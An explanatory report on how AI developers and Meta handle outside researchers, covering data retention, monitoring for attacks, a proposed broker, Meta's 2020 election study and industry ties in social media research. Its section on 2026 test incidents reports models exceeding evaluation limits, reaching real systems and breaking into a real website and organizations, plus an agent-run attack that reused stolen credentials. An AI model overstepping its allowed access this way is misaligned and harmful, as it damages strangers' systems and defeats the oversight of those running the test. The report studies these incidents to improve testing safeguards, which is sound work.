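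Google DeepMind said of Gemini 3.1 Pro that it doesn't log or keep testers' prompts or the model's answers, in order to protect the testers' intellectual property. Where both sides agree, testers share them with the company so that it can assess and reduce risks. OpenAI offers zero data retention on request, "if technically feasible," but says it isn't always possible with new models or products.

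Google DeepMind therefore seems to protect testers' questions better than OpenAI does, even though its terms for publishing results look stricter. A tester who plans to reuse her questions on many models may care more about whether the company logs them, while one with an urgent warning will care more about the publishing terms. But testers can't check whether a company is keeping logs.

OpenAI doesn't explain what makes zero data retention infeasible before release, but its terms for public models give some idea. OpenAI excludes several features that have to store data to work, including file uploads, retraining a model on a customer's examples, and running large batches of requests. Anthropic also excludes beta products unless it has agreed otherwise with the customer, and it keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them. An unreleased model may well run on unfinished software that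 nobody has yet adapted to work without storing data.

A tester who can't get zero data retention has to decide whether to use her best questions. If she does, she learns more about the current model but risks spoiling the test for later models.

### The security case for keeping logs

A developer that keeps no logs may miss an attack, because each message can look harmless by itself. In an example that OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

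Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one such attack, which targeted about 50 organizations and which Anthropic had documented that September. One AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days, including data from organizations that previously had zero data retention. It said it wouldn't train on the data. In August it acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't copy it. The reason for the rule was probably security, since a company would be unlikely to risk losing banks and law firms to read a few researchers' questions.

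Anthropic and OpenAI have since found ways to look for such attacks without letting their staff read the text. Bloomberg's Rachel Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's customers can now keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which scans the data from time to time. If the software finds something suspicious, it sends the customer a detailed alert and also alerts Anthropic, which can't see the conversations. The public beta began in November 2026.

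OpenAI previewed a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem, and the customer can share more details to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

So a developer can meet at least some of its security needs without reading researchers' prompts. Both companies built these systems for business customers, who had objected to handing over their data, but the same systems could protect a researcher's unpublished test.

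### The test incidents of 2026

Outside testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, models reached real systems on the internet during two outside evaluations. OpenAI (2026) described both incidents in a statement on August 4.

The UK AI Security Institute had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off some of their safeguards to see what they could do. It hadn't told them exactly how they were allowed to use the internet. It found 19 events in which a model went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models.

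Irregular, a security company that tests models, told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that website. Irregular reported related incidents with other developers' models.

These incidents are a serious argument for direct control by the developer. A tester can accidentally harm strangers, and the model's developer will get some of the blame. In tests like these, the model's instructions to its tools pass through the developer's systems, so the developer could in principle spot an agent going too far and stop it.

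Still, OpenAI credits the testers with discovering both incidents and doesn't mention any alarm from its own monitoring. The UK institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on August 3, and Irregular told the company on July 29.

Keeping tests inside the company doesn't make them safe, since developers have also lost control of models in their own tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during the company's internal cyber testing. According to Mint's *When AI goes rogue*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models broke into several organizations' systems during evaluations. The victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

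In its August 4 statement, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing in the following weeks but did not announce finished rules. The review would cover how to identify risky evaluations, agree on their scope, isolate and monitor them, and decide when to stop them. It would also cover requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how quickly testers should report an incident.

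OpenAI has been more specific about its own research. Two weeks later it announced tighter limits on internet access for risky work and said its safety teams should get an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. By November it was monitoring models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the outcome of its review of outside testing.

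Most items in that review wouldn't require control over findings. A developer can insist on a well-isolated test environment without knowing what the tester hopes to find. Agreeing on scope and assessing requests for weaker safeguards are more delicate, because testing a model without safeguards is most likely to reveal its worst abilities. If OpenAI refused such a request, readers might never learn what the test would have found. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing its security conditions and accepting any test that meets them.

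### Who could hold the logs instead

A developer could promise to open researchers' logs only when something looks suspicious. OpenAI already reserves the right to do this with some customers who have zero data retention. For severe risks, and after written notice, it may keep content that its software flags and let staff read it.

This would protect most customers fairly well, but it wouldn't do much for safety researchers, because testing a model's safeguards looks a lot like attacking them. Imagine 1,000 researchers with access to a less restricted model, two of whom are attackers. The software flags 90% of attackers and 20% of honest researchers:

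Attackers flagged: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

Honest researchers flagged: 998 × 0.2 ≈ 200

Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real, and the developer's staff could read the work of about 200 honest researchers. Those researchers would tend to be the ones testing its safeguards hardest.

A broker could handle the same alerts with less risk to the research. It would store the logs and hold the keys, while the developer's software scanned the logs. When an alert came in, the broker would compare the flagged prompts with the project it had approved. If a researcher had permission to test whether the model helps with phishing emails, prompts about phishing would be expected. The broker would pass on only the cases it couldn't explain, so the developer's staff would never see the other tests.

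The developer would still need some powers of its own. OpenAI points out that attackers can coordinate across accounts, and a broker sees only the accounts it manages. A university office may be closed when an alert comes in, so the developer has good reason to keep its power to cut off access in an emergency. For tests like those in July, the people running the test environment also need to be able to shut it down, because reading the log the next day would be too late.

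The broker would also be an attractive target for thieves, because it would hold a large collection of prompts that get past safeguards, along with the answers. It would need much better security than most university departments have. Storage shouldn't cost much. Anthropic told Metz that it expects the storage fees under its own system to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

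Neither company seems to have offered such a system to outside testers of unreleased models. For public models, a broker might not have to wait for a special program. OpenAI offers its system to eligible business and API customers, and a university that manages access for researchers could apply to become an eligible customer.

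## Meta's 2020 election study and its outside observer

Outsiders usually have to rely on contracts, application forms and a few testers' reports to learn how AI developers treat researchers. Social media offers a case with much better evidence. In 2020 Meta began a large study with university researchers to learn how its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, affected that year's US presidential election. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, followed the project for three years as its official observer and then published his judgment of how independent it was.

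Wagner watched about 350 online meetings and two days of meetings in person, more than 500 hours in all. He did 41 interviews with people on both sides and read emails, drafts and the journals' reviews. He described what he saw to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, a few days after the first results came out. No AI developer's access program seems to have had an observer like him. Meta was in much the same position as the developer of a closed model, though a news feed isn't a language model.

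### Who controlled what

Meta's researchers started the project by approaching two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. The founders of Social Science One, a broker for Facebook data, had recommended them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 colleagues, so Meta didn't pick most of the team. But Wagner pointed out that the scholars already had connections with Social Science One, so one could argue that Meta had vetted them in advance.

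The academics proposed the research questions and designs. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The academic lead authors had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta couldn't block any result. This arrangement gave the academics more freedom than OpenAI gives its pre-release testers.

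The team also preregistered its studies, filing its hypotheses and methods with an outside registry before it had the data. Preregistration makes it hard to drop an unwelcome result quietly, or to keep changing the analysis until it gives a better result. Meta's executives weren't supposed to see the first papers until a few weeks before publication, so they had less time to prepare a response than with an ordinary internal study.

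Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They also turned down temporary jobs at Meta, which academics who work with social media companies often accept because employees can use the raw data. By refusing, the team avoided a financial tie but never held the data on individual users. Meta's researchers worked with those data, while the academics checked the code and could watch on a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran analyses. For Facebook's users as a whole, the academics got only aggregated figures.

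Other researchers can now check some of this work. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) state in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that data from the project, without users' identities, are in an archive at the University of Michigan. The archive's staff, not Meta's, vet applications to use the data to verify the findings or for other research on elections.

### Three changes to the feed

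The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Three describe experiments on people who had agreed to take part. For three months around the election, Meta changed some participants' feeds and left others' unchanged. The participants also answered surveys about politics.

| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of the algorithm's ranking | 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook, 22.1% more on Instagram | No significant change |
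| No reshared posts | 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources; less than half as much political news | No significant change, though people knew less about the news |
| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | Such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of the feed | No measurable change |

The last of these experiments had 23,377 participants, all US Facebook users. Nyhan and colleagues tested for effects on eight political attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and ruled out any larger than 0.12 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, so the experiment could have detected quite small changes.

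*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Participants with this feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge and their dislike of the other side stayed much the same.

The fourth paper measured which political news people saw, without changing anyone's feed, and found that liberals and conservatives saw very different stories. Of the political links that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false, 97% reached more conservatives than liberals, although these links were a very small share of the total.

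These are strong results on a fairly narrow question. Most participants had used Facebook for years and also got political news from television and friends. The experiments ran for three months at the end of a bitter campaign, when it is hard to change people's minds. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't capture effects that had built up over years, and that reducing like-minded content might have less effect than increasing it. The experiments show that some much-discussed changes to the feed wouldn't have calmed American politics in late 2020, but not whether Facebook had helped to divide it.

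### Wagner's verdict

Wagner published his assessment in *Science* as "Independence by Permission." He found the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, and he credited the academics with papers they couldn't have written without Meta. But he advised against using the project as a model because Meta decided how much independence the academics had.

Wagner measured the project against several conditions for independent research. It failed two outright, because Meta paid for everything and the academics had no raw data. It partly met a third, that outsiders should be able to learn from insiders how the platform works. The academics learned a great deal about how Meta collects and stores data, but former employees told him that Meta's researchers, while truthful, probably wouldn't volunteer information nobody had asked for.

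The academics leading one of the *Science* papers wanted data on who follows whom, but Meta wouldn't give them data on individuals. After the journal had accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have had some. When the academic objected that Meta had refused, the researcher explained that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta's staff had held back or misunderstood the request. Either way, the academics could ask only for data they knew about. Wagner saw no similar reluctance in discussions of method, where Meta's researchers were keen to help and the academics made the final choice.

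Meta also limited the experiments to changes such as switching the feed to chronological order, although some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarization. It isn't clear which of the three permitted grounds covered this restriction. Meta may have considered new features impractical because they would have taken engineering time.

The order of the papers worried Wagner too. Meta's researchers told him that the experiments were least likely to show large effects, and they recommended finishing those first. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, which quotes the news report in *Science*, he says this could be read as an attempt to get early publicity that would discourage regulation. The order also had an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyze and appeal to leading journals, and the academics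 agreed to it. But a broad study of the information on Facebook had to wait, even though its lead author, an assistant professor, needed the paper for tenure.

Publishing the papers in a different order might not have changed the headlines much. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project, describes an experiment that removed political ads from people's feeds for six weeks before the election. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or political knowledge. Wagner had expected some of the later papers to be less flattering to Meta, but this one was no less flattering than the earlier ones.

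Wagner thought Meta's researchers wanted academic partners mainly to make the findings more credible. If he was right, Meta benefited from giving up control over publication, since few people would have believed a reassuring study that the company could have blocked. Meta could keep control of the data without losing much credibility, because readers pay less attention to who holds the data than to who wrote the paper.

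Wagner recommended that future projects give academics raw data and more time to prepare, and that the law protect company researchers who share what they know. He told Times Higher Education (*Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, 2023) that the work was good but hurried, because the team had only a few months before the election. He doubted that academics elsewhere could copy the team's rule against taking Meta's money, because the Americans' universities could pay for research assistants and even a public relations firm.

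### How Meta and *Science* presented the results

The academics controlled their papers but not what Meta said about them. On the day of publication, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, summed up the findings in a blog post, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023). He wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful" polarization or have meaningful effects on political attitudes.

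The word "alone" makes the first claim easy to defend. As Wagner told Hendrix, no serious researcher blames social media alone for political division, which is much older than Facebook. The second claim goes further than three months of data can support. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which Stroud said the papers didn't support all of Clegg's statements and that his comment was "not the statement we would make."

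Clegg also assured readers that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout." He called Wagner an independent observer and quoted him on the lack of any effect on polarization, but he left out Wagner's conclusion about independence. A reader of the post would have thought Wagner endorsed the whole arrangement.

The academics did win one argument about publicity, when strong objections from Stroud and Tucker persuaded Meta to hold Clegg's statement until the papers came out. An earlier release would have left reporters with only the company's account of findings they couldn't yet read.

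*Science*'s own interpretation was also open to criticism. The journal titled its package of papers "Wired to Split." Reason describes the cover as showing two groups in red and blue facing away from each other on either side of the Meta logo. Meta and some of the outside researchers asked the journal to add a question mark to the title, according to Platformer. The journal thought its presentation was fair. Meagan Phelan, who worked on the package, had told Meta that the research suggested its algorithms were an important part of what keeps people divided.

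The cover line fits the findings about news better than those about attitudes. Liberals and conservatives saw different stories, but none of the three experiments made them measurably more or less hostile to each other. The algorithm's role in separating their news is also disputed. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, argues that Facebook's ranking didn't increase partisan segregation overall. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* points out that the algorithm showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did.

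Clegg had an obvious interest in a mild conclusion, and a journal gets more attention for a dramatic cover. The request for a question mark suggests that some of the academics thought the journal's version was too strong, as Stroud had thought Clegg's was.

### The feed that changed during the experiment

A more serious criticism followed in September 2024, when Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had changed Facebook's normal feed during the experiment. After the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures it called "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with the normal feed, but they hadn't reported these measures in their paper.

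The experiment lasted from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the normal feed than in the chronological one. The table above shows the same result as a 68.8% increase from the normal feed to the chronological one. Readers could easily have concluded that Facebook's algorithm usually protects people from misinformation to this extent.

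Bagchi and colleagues checked this with another Facebook dataset, which covers links to more than a thousand news sources. From November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy news was about 24% lower than at other times. They concluded that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of the reported 40.9%.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Let the amount of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed be 100, so that the normal feed had about 59. If the emergency measures had reduced the normal feed's amount by 24% for the whole experiment, then without them it would have had:

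59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78

But the experiment had already run for 40 of its 91 days by November 3. A 24% reduction over the other 51 days averages about 13% over the whole period, which gives:

59 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 68

| Assumption about the emergency measures | Untrustworthy content in the normal feed without them (chronological feed = 100) | Reduction due to the usual algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| They had no effect | 59 | 41% |
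| They reduced it by 24% from November 3 | 68 | 32% |
| They reduced it by 24% throughout | 78 | 22% |

Under all three assumptions, the usual algorithm still shows people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed does, but the benefit could be about half the reported size. The calculation also assumes that the measures did not affect the chronological feed and that the two sets of data are comparable. They are only roughly comparable, because Guess and colleagues classed a source as untrustworthy if it had two or more reports against it, while Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news outlets. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a surge of election misinformation could have hidden part of the drop.

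The criticism does less damage to the findings on attitudes. If the emergency measures made the two feeds more different than usual, they are unlikely to explain why people's attitudes didn't differ. The experiment with like-minded sources is probably safer still, because both groups had a version of the ranked feed and Meta's changes should have affected them similarly. However, Bagchi and colleagues warn that other results from the chronological experiment might not hold at another time. These could include the finding about like-minded political content that critics of "Wired to Split" rely on.

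Guess and colleagues wrote that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This caveat is fair, but readers couldn't learn from it that the system in the experiment had itself changed halfway through. In response to the criticism, Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The company and its academic partners said that Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions. If Meta did tell the academics about the measures, the academics share responsibility for leaving them out of the paper.

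Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, didn't think the paper needed a correction, but another election was coming and he cared about how people cited it. He and a colleague published an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), which called for more attention to research in this area. *Science* published a correction in December (Guess, 2024), though it may have concerned something else.

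Platformer mentioned the emergency measures on the day the first papers came out. But Meta has never published the dates and effects of most of the 63 changes, so even readers who knew about them couldn't adjust the results to account for them. In *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, Jackson (2024) argues that the public should know more.

Preregistration didn't help, because it committed the academics to a detailed plan for comparing two feeds but left Meta free to change one of them. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could use this freedom to look better when it knows it is being studied. They don't show that Meta did so, and Meta had a good reason to act against false claims about the election. A dated public list of major changes to the feed would let readers check whether any happened during a study. Researchers who test a closed AI model for several months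 need a similar list, since the developer can change the model's safeguards between tests.

### What a broker could and couldn't add

Facebook had already tried working with researchers through a broker, Social Science One, which the political scientist Gary King and the legal scholar Nate Persily founded in 2018. It aimed to give academics data on social media's effect on democracy while protecting users' privacy and the company's interests. Researchers applied to it for access instead of negotiating with Facebook themselves.

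Its main dataset covers web links shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times. For each link, it gives figures such as how many people saw, clicked on or shared it. Facebook added random noise to the figures so that nobody could identify individual users. It had reason to be careful, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data, had begun with an academic's research.

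The data took a long time to arrive. Social Science One announced the full dataset in February 2020 (Price, 2020, *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*). By then, according to Platformer, the delays had driven away the project's biggest backers. As the broker, Social Science One could select researchers and negotiate, but it couldn't make Facebook work faster. The dataset later grew to about 57 million links, according to Social Science One's *Request for Proposals*.

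In September 2021, researchers learned that the data were incomplete. Facebook had accidentally left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it couldn't detect. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook called it a technical error and apologized to about three dozen researchers on their monthly call, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

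The mistake doesn't look like an attempt to deceive anyone, because it made Facebook look worse. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note*, repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data, which Facebook had offered them early. In the original data, 10% of clicks in December 2018 went to fake news. In the corrected data, it was 7%. If the missing half of users clicked on as many links as the others, only about 4% of their clicks went to fake news:

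(10% + 4%) ÷ 2 = 7%

The earlier analysis's main conclusion still held: the dataset exaggerates the amount of fake news on Facebook because it leaves out links that few people share publicly. The exaggeration fell from about four times to three times. Other papers may have been affected more, since a study of people without strong political views would have lost most of its subjects.

Bagchi and colleagues used Social Science One's dataset to check the 2020 study, so Platformer seems too harsh in dismissing Social Science One as a project that went nowhere. They had a data-sharing agreement with Meta, but the company didn't fund, oversee or review their work, and it had no say over their research question. Their work produced the strongest criticism of the 2020 study, which Meta had helped to design.

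| | 2020 election study | Social Science One's data on links |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the researchers | Two academics whom Meta had approached | Researchers applied through the broker |
| Who chose the questions | The academics, within limits that Meta set | The researchers, within what the data covered |
| Who held the raw data | Meta | Meta |
| What outsiders found out later | The normal feed had changed during the experiment | Half of US users were missing |

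Social Science One made it easier for people without connections at Meta to study Facebook, but its researchers still depended on the company for complete data. One of them, Cody Buntain, said afterwards that they should have demanded more proof that the data were valid (quoted in Werdmuller, 2021, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*). A broker could insist on such proof before it accepts a dataset, for example by asking for the number of users in each country and comparing it with the figures a company gives its investors. That check might well have revealed the missing half.

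A broker wouldn't have revealed the dates of the 63 emergency measures, because it can't check for information it doesn't know to request. It also can't make a company keep sharing data. When Bagchi and colleagues published their criticism, Facebook hadn't updated the dataset since 2022. A broker could overcome such a refusal only with an enforceable contract or a law giving researchers a right to the data.

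## Social media research and the effect of company ties on a field

The academics in Meta's election study took no money from the company. Many other social media researchers have industry ties, meaning that a company has funded or employed them, or its staff have co-written papers with them. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a preprint by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), suggests that about half of the field's papers in leading journals have such a tie, and that readers usually can't tell.

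### How the researchers found the ties

The team searched *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals for articles that mention social media or a platform such as Facebook in the title or abstract. It kept a core of 295 articles, by 1,210 authors, that cite much the same earlier work. The team listed every year in which each author received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or wrote papers with their employees. Most of the data came from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly papers, and the rest came from the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. The team then checked every funding and employment tie by hand against a separate source.

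An article counted as tied if at least one author had a tie to any of the four companies within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. The article didn't have to mention that company's platform, because research on one platform can also affect its competitors.

| What the team counted | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with a company employee among the authors | 8% | 5–12% |
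| Articles that declare a competing interest | 13% | 10–17% |
| Articles with a tie that readers could find anywhere in the text | 20% | 15–25% |
| Articles with any tie the team could find | 49% | 43–55% |
| Authors with a tie | 21% | 19–23% |
| Academic editors with a tie | 34% | 23–43% |
| Named peer reviewers with a tie | 29.9% | 19.9–39.9% |

A careful reader would therefore have spotted ties in about 59 of the 295 articles, while the team found them in about 145. Even among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% (36–49%) had a tie.

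Confusion about co-authorship, the most common kind of tie, doesn't seem to explain the gap in disclosure. Some of these authors may not have thought of an old joint paper as a competing interest, but the mix of funding, co-authorship and employment was much the same whether or not an article disclosed its ties. Disclosure also doesn't seem to have improved over time.

The true share of articles with company ties is probably higher than 49%, because companies don't announce every grant. The team could also check editors' CVs, and found that public records had captured only 14% (5–25%) of the years in which editors had company funding. The team couldn't see gifts, shares or most consulting.

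On the other hand, "half of the papers" sounds like half of the researchers, and only about one author in five has a tie. Articles have several authors, and one tie is enough. If 21% of authors have ties, an article by three people picked at random has about an even chance of including one of them:

1 − 0.79³ ≈ 51%

Outsiders can't check the count because the team withheld its data to avoid identifying individuals. The authors disclose their own company ties, as they recommend. They report, among other things, that Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences two of them attended, and that a research center to which the same two belong has received funding and cloud credits from Microsoft.

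### A small group with long relationships

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also measured each author's support in company-years. An author whom Meta funded for three years and Google for two has five company-years, and joint papers with company staff count in the same way. The average was 1.27 (1.05–1.55) and the maximum was 33. The top 10% of authors, about 121 people, held 79% of the total, or roughly ten company-years each.

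Some of this concentration is expected because most authors have no company ties. If the fifth of authors with ties had all received equal support, the top 10% of all authors would still have held about 48% of it. Their actual share was 79%, so the companies have worked with some people much more than with others.

Researchers with company ties also tend to be prominent. Authors with three or more articles in the sample were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. The companies may seek out well-known researchers, or their support may help researchers become well known. A prolific author also has more co-authors, so at least one is more likely to work for Meta.

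Prominent researchers often decide what others can publish. The team identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the articles. Editors with recent company ties handled 35% (27–42%) of those articles, and none of the published articles mentioned these ties. Of the articles these editors handled, 11% (5–18%) were by the editor's recent co-authors. The team found no such cases among editors without ties, but the 11% represents only about six articles.

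The preprint's most striking claim is that no more than one article in five is free of industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. This rests partly on an estimate, because journals rarely name reviewers. The team knew of ties among the authors or editors of 194 articles. For the other 101, it assumed two anonymous reviewers each, with the same rate of ties as the 82 reviewers whose names were public. A rough version of the sum is:

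Chance that at least one of two reviewers has a tie: 1 − 0.701² ≈ 51%

Articles with a tie: 194 + (101 × 0.51) ≈ 245, or 83% of 295

The team's own estimate is 79.9% (74–85%), but reviewers who agree to publish their names may not be typical. The team also counts an article as tied if one reviewer wrote a single paper with a Google employee three years earlier, which is a very weak form of influence.

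Articles with company ties get about twice as much attention as the others in academic citations, news stories, policy documents and social media posts. This could be because companies promote them, because the authors were already famous, or because the articles use data that nobody else has. The last reason would be an argument for working with companies.

### Which topics have fewer ties

If companies influence what a field studies, company ties should be more common in some topics than in others. The team sorted the articles into five topics by the earlier work they cite. The share of articles with ties was close to the overall 49% in mental health, political behavior and social network analysis. It was higher in research on how people share misinformation and lower in research on platform dynamics.

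Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that companies direct attention to users' choices and away from platform design. The published research is consistent with this concern. Articles on misinformation often report experiments on why people share false headlines, and a company would probably rather fund those than a study of its own algorithm. There are nearly twice as many articles on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics. The misinformation articles each get about half as many academic citations, but together they get considerably more public attention.

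The label "platform dynamics" may be a little misleading, though. The words that distinguish these abstracts concern the structure and dynamics of networks, so some of the articles are probably mathematical work that doesn't need a company's help or threaten its interests.

### Cause or selection

A company's money may have drawn researchers to study misinformation, or the company may have picked people who already studied it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell which. Researchers might also have sought out companies because they needed data for their experiments.

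The answer matters because the remedies differ. If money changes what people study or conclude, disclosure warns readers, and researchers can refuse the money. If companies only pick people who would have said the same things anyway, the field would still favor the companies even if every paper were honest and fully disclosed its ties. Other funders would then have to support the neglected work. The team could partly settle this with data it already has, by comparing what each author studied before and after her first company tie.

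The preprint also doesn't compare the quality or findings of tied and untied work on the same topic, so a tied article may be just as good. It can't separate the effect of access programs from that of grants and jobs either. Academics on the 2020 election study count as tied because they wrote papers with Meta's staff, while someone who only received data from a company might not count.

In October 2026, a US lawsuit over harm to teenagers made public a set of internal documents that give better evidence of what some people at Meta wanted. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) describes Meta's lawyers resisting a study of young people that the company's own researchers were running with the University of Chicago. The researchers asked, "If the study only included questions about social support/positive outcomes would legal approve?" Other documents discuss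 working with the National Academies on young people's mental health in order to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore." According to *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026), if that failed, Meta could work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded."

O'Connor co-wrote the preprint, so she isn't a neutral reader, but the quotations are hard to explain away. They match the shortage of company ties in research on platforms, though they don't show how Meta chose which academics to fund.

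The same documents include a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for poor mental health among teenagers, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. UA.News' *Meta discussed a way to turn academics against psychologist Haidt*, which relays a report in The Verge, points out that the notes may record early ideas and that nobody knows whether Meta acted on them. One executive apparently hoped that the statistician Andrew Gelman would write a critical piece, but Gelman says in Heer's *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* (2026) that Meta had never contacted him about Haidt. Researchers can hold views that suit a company without having any tie to it, but Candice Odgers, a professor who has criticized Haidt's book, still had to deny in *No. I was not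 paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (2026) that Meta funds her research.

O'Connor reports that academics with company funding or collaborations have asked the team to tone down the preprint, called it polemical, objected to the comparison with tobacco and vouched for their friends at Meta. She lists no objections to the counts, though a critic might have listed different objections.

### How a company can bias a field of honest researchers

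Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, use a case from medicine to explain how selection works. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to test whether the drugs helped patients live longer, but such tests took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the quicker method, and researchers who used it published a great deal, wrote textbooks and advised the US drug regulator. When Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing them more strictly, the companies canceled his contracts.

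In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly more. But Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with the companies, so their money hadn't changed his opinion.

Holman and Bruner then built a simulation in which nobody can be corrupt. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments, one with a 50% success rate and the other, which a company sells, with 45%. The researchers share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability, but each has her own method, which may make a treatment look better or worse than it is. Occasionally someone leaves, and a newcomer learns the method of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes its treatment look more than three percentage points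 better than it is.

Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. The company had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because it had no methods to choose between. When methods varied, the group sometimes failed to settle on the better treatment even without company money.

A simpler example, which leaves out the updating of beliefs, shows how this can build up. Suppose 100 researchers study whether a platform harms teenagers. Half use short surveys, which find harm in 20% of studies. The other half follow teenagers for years and find harm in 60%. Everyone writes one paper per round, and company money lets each survey researcher write a second. In the first round:

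Survey papers: 50 × 2 = 100, of which 20 find harm

Long-term papers: 50 × 1 = 50, of which 30 find harm

Share of papers that find harm: 50 ÷ 150 ≈ 33%

After each round, half the researchers in each group retire, and newcomers take up the two methods in proportion to the number of papers just published using each.

| Round | Researchers who use surveys | Papers that use surveys | Papers that find harm |
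|---|---|---|---|
| Any round, without company money | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 50 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 58 | 74% | 31% |
| 3 | 66 | 80% | 28% |
| 4 | 73 | 84% | 26% |

If the company stopped paying after the fourth round, 79 of the 100 researchers in the next round would still use surveys, and 29% of new papers would find harm, compared with 40% if it had never paid anyone. This difference arises even though no researcher in the example changes her mind or hides a result.

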